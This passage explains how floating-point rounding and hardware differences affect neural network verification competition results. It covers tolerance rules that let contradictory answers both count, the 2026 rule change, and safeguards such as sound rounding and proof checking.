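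Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample could be valid on one machine and invalid on another. They therefore calculated the 2025 results twice, once without a tolerance and once accepting violations within a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. nnenum also overtook NNV.

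Such a tolerance can make two contradictory answers count as correct. If the threshold in the example is 2.1000005, one verifier can correctly prove UNSAT while another submits (1, 1), which meets the condition within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise tools that answered UNSAT.

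A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. In the example, the two limits would then be slightly above 2.1, and both leaves would stay open. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for their tool on CPUs. Proof checking is another safeguard, and gaps in PICID's proof did expose a doubtful UNSAT answer. Neither method accounts for rounding in the deployed network unless the verifier also models how that network performs its calculations. Even if a proof in exact arithmetic shows that y stays below 2.1000001, a single-precision program could output a slightly larger number.
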